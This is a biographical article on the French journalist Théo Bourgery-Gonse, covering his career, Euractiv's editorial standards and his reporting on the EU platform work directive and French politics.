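# Théo Bourgery-Gonse: his career and his reporting for Euractiv

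## Education and career, from financial regulation to reporting in Georgia

Théo Bourgery-Gonse is a French journalist who reports on Georgia and the South Caucasus, which also includes Armenia and Azerbaijan. In February 2026, his X profile described him as an independent reporter in Tbilisi, Georgia's capital, and listed four French outlets: the public broadcasters RFI, France 24 and France Culture, and the investigative news site Mediapart. He previously covered technology, economics and French politics for Euractiv, a news organisation that reports on European Union policy, with a particular interest in people who work through digital platforms such as Uber or Deliveroo.

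He holds a bachelor's degree from McGill University in Montreal and a master's from the London School of Economics, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Théo Bourgery-Gonse*, a short biography from his time at Euractiv. Before Euractiv he worked on the Brexit negotiations at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator of financial firms and markets. The British government led those talks, and the FCA gave it technical advice on financial services. The biography gives no dates, but formal negotiations ran from June 2017 to December 2020, so the job fell in or close to those years. The biography also doesn't give his degree subjects or mention any earlier journalism.

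### Reporter at Euractiv

Bourgery-Gonse worked from Paris for Euractiv, where his title was "tech & economics reporter". It is unclear when he started. He may have moved between Euractiv's French and EU technology desks, but this is unconfirmed.

Christophe Leclercq founded Euractiv in 1999. Its reporters cover EU policy while officials and politicians are still arguing over a text, and they work in eight subject teams, called "hubs", including Technology, Economy and Politics. Partner outlets across Europe add national coverage and translate articles into thirteen languages. The audience is largely professional. *René Moerland*, the European Economic Congress's biography of Euractiv's chief executive, lists EU institutions, national governments and public affairs professionals among its readers. By mid-2024, Euractiv belonged to Mediahuis, a Belgian media group, according to a staff biography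 on Euractiv's site.

Luca Bertuzzi, a former technology editor at Euractiv, oversaw four reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to *Luca Bertuzzi*, his biography at MLex, the regulatory news service he joined afterwards. A technology reporter in Paris fits that description, but the biography names none of the four. Bertuzzi also reported on platform work himself. In May 2022 he wrote *Leading MEP pushes for tight employment protection*, a Euractiv article on the law that Bourgery-Gonse later followed, but one byline is poor evidence of who else was on the team by then.

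Euractiv promises coverage "in full impartiality", without favour to any government, institution, political party or pressure group. It also calls itself pro-European, supports European integration and wants its journalism to help Europe advance. These two commitments are compatible if impartiality means neutrality between the sides in a policy dispute, not neutrality about the EU itself. Its journalists have to avoid party-political activity and campaigning, refuse gifts that might compromise them, and disclose conflicts of interest.

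At least two editors check every article. The editor of the relevant hub first checks the facts, drawing on knowledge of the policy. A second editor reviews structure and style and checks the facts again. If in doubt, the second editor consults the reporter and the hub editor and looks for the same information in another credible source. Reporters name their sources by default. After consulting an editor, they may withhold a name if publishing it would endanger the source, or if they could not otherwise publish important facts and have no alternative source. The second exception matters in EU reporting because much of the bargaining over laws takes place in private.

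### How the EU makes a law

An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the European Commission to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers negotiate and adopt laws. The Parliament and the Council each work out a position. In the Parliament, a committee prepares the position, led by a rapporteur, the member responsible for steering the text. In the Council, Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, prepares the ministers' decisions, and the country that holds the six-month presidency looks for a majority. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue to settle a common text. Their deal is provisional until the Parliament and the Council approve it.

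The platform work directive, the 2024 EU law on people who work through digital platforms, nearly failed at that last stage. The Commission proposed it in December 2021. Agence Europe's *European Parliament committee ready to take position on ‘digital platform workers’ directive* reported that the Parliament's Employment Committee was due to adopt its position on a report by the Italian member Elisabetta Gualmini on 12 December 2022. Negotiators reached a trilogue deal in December 2023, but a blocking minority of member states stopped it in the Council. Social Europe's *Platform work directive* explained that Belgium then had to find enough support before its presidency ended in June 2024, the month of the European elections. Member states accepted a compromise on 11 March, according to Social Europe's *‘Gig’ workers in Europe* (2024), and the Parliament approved it on 24 April (Euractiv,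 2024). The French government had been among the fiercest opponents of the December text, so a reporter in Paris was close to one of the main obstacles to the law, which most of Euractiv's staff followed from Brussels.

### Departure and work from Georgia

Euractiv changed several of its senior staff in early 2024. René Moerland, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, took charge in January. Anna Brunetti arrived as economy editor in February, Eliza Gkritsi as technology editor in March, and Laurent Geslin as head of the Paris office in April. Bourgery-Gonse covered technology and economics from Paris, so the last three appointments involved both his subjects and his office. He probably stayed through the change, since he shared a new Euractiv article on 16 September 2024. He had left by February 2026, when his X profile described him as independent.

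That profile is also the evidence for his work from Georgia, and it names outlets but not individual articles. Conditions for the press there have deteriorated sharply. *Unprecedented crackdown in Georgia*, published by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF), lists 600 attacks on the press in a single year, a figure from the Center for Media, Information and Social Studies. RSF also reported that Giorgi Mamniashvili, a journalist for the channel TV Pirveli, disappeared on 22 November 2025 after covering a demonstration in central Tbilisi. Several hours later the police confirmed that they were holding him, and his lawyer reported degrading treatment.

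Foreign reporters also risk being refused entry to Georgia. In *Отказ во въезде* ("Entry refused", 2025), RSF reported that Georgian authorities had turned away two French journalists within about two months. One of them, Clément Girardot, had worked in Georgia for more than ten years when border officials refused him entry on 12 February 2025 without a valid reason. His complaint was unsuccessful. The other, a photojournalist, went to court on 10 April over his expulsion. Bourgery-Gonse was not one of the two, but as a French freelancer living in Tbilisi, he faces the same risk whenever he returns from abroad.

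## Reporting for Euractiv on platform work, AI and French politics

At Euractiv, Bourgery-Gonse specialised in the gig economy, the market for short jobs that people find through apps. The only work from those years that is easy to identify as his is one article about French lobbying, two threads on X and a podcast. He may well have written more, since Euractiv's *Gig economy* topic page lists about twenty articles on the platform work directive from June 2023 to April 2024 without naming their authors.

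### What the directive changes

More than 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms in 2022, according to the European Parliament's online explainer *Gig economy*, which projected 43 million by 2025. Platforms classed 93% of them as self-employed, perhaps five million of them wrongly. Self-employed people generally lack employees' usual rights to a minimum wage, paid leave and sick pay. A worker who disputed the classification usually had to prove in court that the platform was an employer.

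The presumption of employment shifts that burden to the platform. Suppose a meal delivery platform calls a rider self-employed, but sets her fee for each delivery, tracks her by GPS and offers her fewer orders if she turns too many down. Once she shows these facts, a court treats her as an employee unless the platform proves that she works for herself. A freelance translator who sets her own prices and chooses her own clients would stay self-employed.

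Governments disagreed mainly over how much the rider should have to show before the presumption applied. The early drafts listed signs of control, such as a cap on pay or electronic supervision, and required a minimum number of them. A higher minimum would have left more workers outside the presumption.

| Text | What triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, December 2021 | Two of five signs of control |
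| Parliament's position, February 2023 | No minimum number of signs |
| Council's position, June 2023 | Three of seven signs |
| Provisional deal, December 2023 | Two of five signs |
| Final directive, 2024 | Facts that show control and direction under national law |

The other main part of the directive covers algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or sanction work. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers gain the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. If the app flags the rider for late deliveries, only a human can decide to suspend her account, and she can ask for the reasons in writing. Most of these rights also cover self-employed people, so she keeps those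 even if she loses her case for employee status.

### France's lobbying of the Commission

*How France lobbied against Commission’s proposal on platform workers’ rights* (date unclear) draws on documents obtained by Euractiv. In it, Bourgery-Gonse reported that France had lobbied the Commission heavily and favoured the platforms' position. He wrote that this raised further concerns about collusion between French decision-makers and industry lobbyists. A government can argue the platforms' case because it agrees with them, so proof of lobbying alone doesn't establish collusion.

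Other evidence supports the main finding. In late November 2021, about a week before the Commission published its proposal, several sources told Agence Europe that France disliked the planned presumption and the reversal of the burden of proof. A 2022 French Senate report explains that the Commission wanted to protect workers through their employment status, while France preferred to give self-employed platform workers specific rights. Most member states favoured a presumption, and the report found that France had eventually joined them. The next two years of negotiations showed that this support depended heavily on how the presumption would work.

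The Uber Files, a leak of internal company documents published in 2022, had already raised concerns about collusion by exposing Uber's contacts with Emmanuel Macron when he was France's economy minister. A French parliamentary committee concluded in July 2023 that Macron and Uber had a "hidden deal", Euractiv reported. Deputies from Macron's camp dismissed this as a conspiracy theory.

### The thread of 29 November 2022

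The Czech Republic, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2022, tried to find a majority for a compromise. On 23 November, the member states' ambassadors rejected its text in Coreper. Six days later, Bourgery-Gonse posted a Twitter thread explaining the reasons for the rejection and why it was a setback but not the end of the directive.

The Czechs needed a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. According to Agence Europe, some governments wanted stricter conditions for triggering the presumption, others accepted the Czech text, and others wanted to return to the Commission's more ambitious version. A concession to either group of critics therefore risked losing votes elsewhere. Germany and Italy, which together have about 32% of the EU's population,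 had no official position.

Brave New Europe's *Czech Republic tried to include collective agreements as substitute for legal provisions* quoted Bourgery-Gonse's explanation of Article 20a, a clause he wrote was "surreptitiously added at the last minute" by the Czechs. It would have let a national collective agreement depart from some of the directive's provisions. He called this "arguably a win for platforms", which were pursuing such agreements in France, Finland and the UK.

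He then reported that the Commission feared legal uncertainty and worried that agreements might stray from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He added that the Czechs seemed to have listened, because they had toned down the wording considerably. He used the draft text to work out who would gain, and checked whether it had changed after the Commission objected. The Commission's concerns are reported fact, and he marks "arguably a win" as his own judgement, but he presents "surreptitiously", which is also a judgement, as description.

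Brave New Europe, a website whose Gig Economy Project campaigns for platform workers, asked unions and activists about the clause. Felipe Corredor Álvarez of the Spanish riders' group RidersXDerechos called it a way to override regulation. Ben Ali Brahim, who led the French drivers' union INV, asked why any worker would pay dues to a union that had signed an agreement less favourable than the directive.

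Recent agreements gave the critics some reason to worry. In October 2022, a Belgian union had signed an agreement with Uber that left employment status unresolved, and a British union's agreement with Deliveroo recognised riders as self-employed. In Spain, however, an agreement between two unions and Just Eat included employment rights. Collective bargaining could therefore strengthen the directive's protections as well as weaken them. The critics' strongest argument was against letting agreements go below the legal minimum.

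The ambassadors again failed to agree on 30 November and at another meeting in December. One remaining dispute resembled the one over Article 20a. Under the draft, a platform would not meet a criterion of control if it was only complying with a legal obligation, including one from a collective agreement. Governments interpreted this provision differently, according to Agence Europe's *Digital platform workers directive Czech Presidency of EU Council launches final attempts*. Germany still had no position, and the presidency ended without a deal.

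The Parliament made more progress. In his thread, Bourgery-Gonse had mentioned a vote due in its Employment Committee on 12 December. The committee backed Elisabetta Gualmini's report by 41 votes to 12, as Agence Europe's *Digital platform workers* recorded. On 2 February 2023, the full Parliament voted to start negotiations with the Council. Bourgery-Gonse had been right to see the November vote as a setback.

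He also appeared on a Euractiv podcast with Evi Kiorri.

### The deal that France helped to block

Labour ministers finally agreed on the Council's position on 12 June 2023, under the Swedish presidency. France added a written explanation, the *Statement by France* (2023), in which it committed to protecting all platform workers "regardless of their status". It cited the specific rights that self-employed workers already had through French law and collective bargaining, and its position implied that a rider could have better protection without becoming an employee.

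Negotiations with the Parliament opened on 11 July. Negotiators reached a provisional deal at the seventh trilogue, which ran into the early hours of 13 December. The deal returned to requiring two of five signs of control, an easier test for workers to meet than the Council's three of seven. It failed to win enough support in Coreper on 22 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*. Commersant's *EU deal on platform workers falls apart pushing law into limbo* lists France, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Greece, Finland, Sweden and the three Baltic states among the opponents.

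France and its allies objected that the deal had moved too far from the Council's June position. The French labour minister, Olivier Dussopt, also argued that it would reclassify large numbers of workers, including people who valued their independence. *Will a watered down EU law improve conditions*, a report by the French broadcaster RFI republished by Modern Ghana, covered the dispute. Dussopt's argument has some force, since many people choose platform work for its flexible hours, and an easily triggered presumption of employment could reclassify some who don't want to be employees.

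Supporters of the deal had several replies. Gualmini defended it as balanced. A platform could still rebut the presumption by showing that a worker was independent. Corredor Álvarez had argued in the 2022 dispute that labour law exists because companies have more power than workers, so an agreement between them can't replace regulation. Ali Brahim had called France's alternative, "social dialogue" between platforms and workers, a farce. Neither side could say how many workers would change status, because that depended on how national courts applied the test.

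### From a second failure to adoption

Belgium took over the presidency in January 2024 and moved towards France's demands. On 8 February, negotiators reached a second deal, which dropped the EU-wide list of signs and left the details of the presumption to national law. On 16 February, the ambassadors failed to approve this deal too. The Czech Republic and Ireland now supported it, but France still opposed it, and Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained.

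These four countries were just enough for a blocking minority, which needs at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population. France and Germany have about 34%, and Greece and Estonia brought the total to between 36% and 37%. Estonia therefore had far more influence on the result than its size would suggest. Euractiv later reported that Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, had offered in October 2023 to draft a letter against the directive on the Estonian government's behalf. Bolt dealt directly with an official who had once worked for the company.

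France circulated further changes shortly before the ambassadors met again on 8 March. By then the French left was preparing to campaign on the directive in the European elections. At a meeting of labour ministers on 11 March, Greece and Estonia voted in favour "in the spirit of compromise", which ended the blocking minority. The Parliament approved the directive on 24 April by 554 votes to 56.

The directive's supporters had mixed feelings about the result. In *Platform Directive*, the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) welcomed the directive as a step forward but blamed member states, "especially France", for weakening the text. Social Europe had warned before the final compromise that a weaker law might even limit the freedom of courts in some countries to grant workers employment rights. On the other side, Tomáš Prouza argued in a Euractiv opinion piece that the February text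 would give both platforms and workers less legal clarity than they already had and would not create common rules across the single market. Both sides' criticisms concern the final law's concession to member states, which must each have a presumption but can define much of it themselves.

That makes national legislation unusually important. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, although Estonia had helped to block the directive in 2024. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, because Haász (2026) lists it as a keyword alongside those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

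France is still drafting its legislation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). About half of the countries without a law were debating one at the start of December, and governments that miss the deadline risk fines. Unions also warn that some countries plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing protections. France has therefore not yet settled what riders will have to show before a court presumes that they are employees, the question Bourgery-Gonse followed in Brussels.

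### AI and French politics

It is unclear how much he wrote about AI. No article under his byline on AI, digital policy or French technology companies has been found, including on France's resistance in late 2023 to rules for foundation models (large AI models that can be adapted to many tasks). His name is easy to confuse with Théophane Hartmann's, another Euractiv technology reporter.

His work on French politics is a little easier to trace. In September 2024, he posted a thread on X about Macron's choice of Stéphane Séjourné as France's next European commissioner and the portfolio Macron wanted. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market since 2019, had suddenly withdrawn his bid for a second term on 16 September. Euronews (2024) reported that Breton accused the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, of pressing France to replace him "for personal reasons" and offering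 it a more influential portfolio in return.

The same day, Macron named Séjourné, who was foreign minister at the time and had been his political adviser from 2017 to 2019. De La Feld (2024) reported in *France names Stéphane Séjourné as candidate for EU commissioner* that Macron wanted a portfolio covering industry and technology. Bloomberg's sources described a larger ambition, a new post overseeing all of the EU's efforts to become more competitive. Lake noted in *France Seeks Powerful Exec VP Role For Sejourne In New Commission* that one option was to have three executive vice-presidents, with Séjourné in charge of prosperity and competitiveness.

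Macron got part of what he wanted. Séjourné became executive vice-president for prosperity and industrial strategy, according to his European Commission biography. But von der Leyen appointed six executive vice-presidents, not three, and gave technology to another, Henna Virkkunen of Finland.
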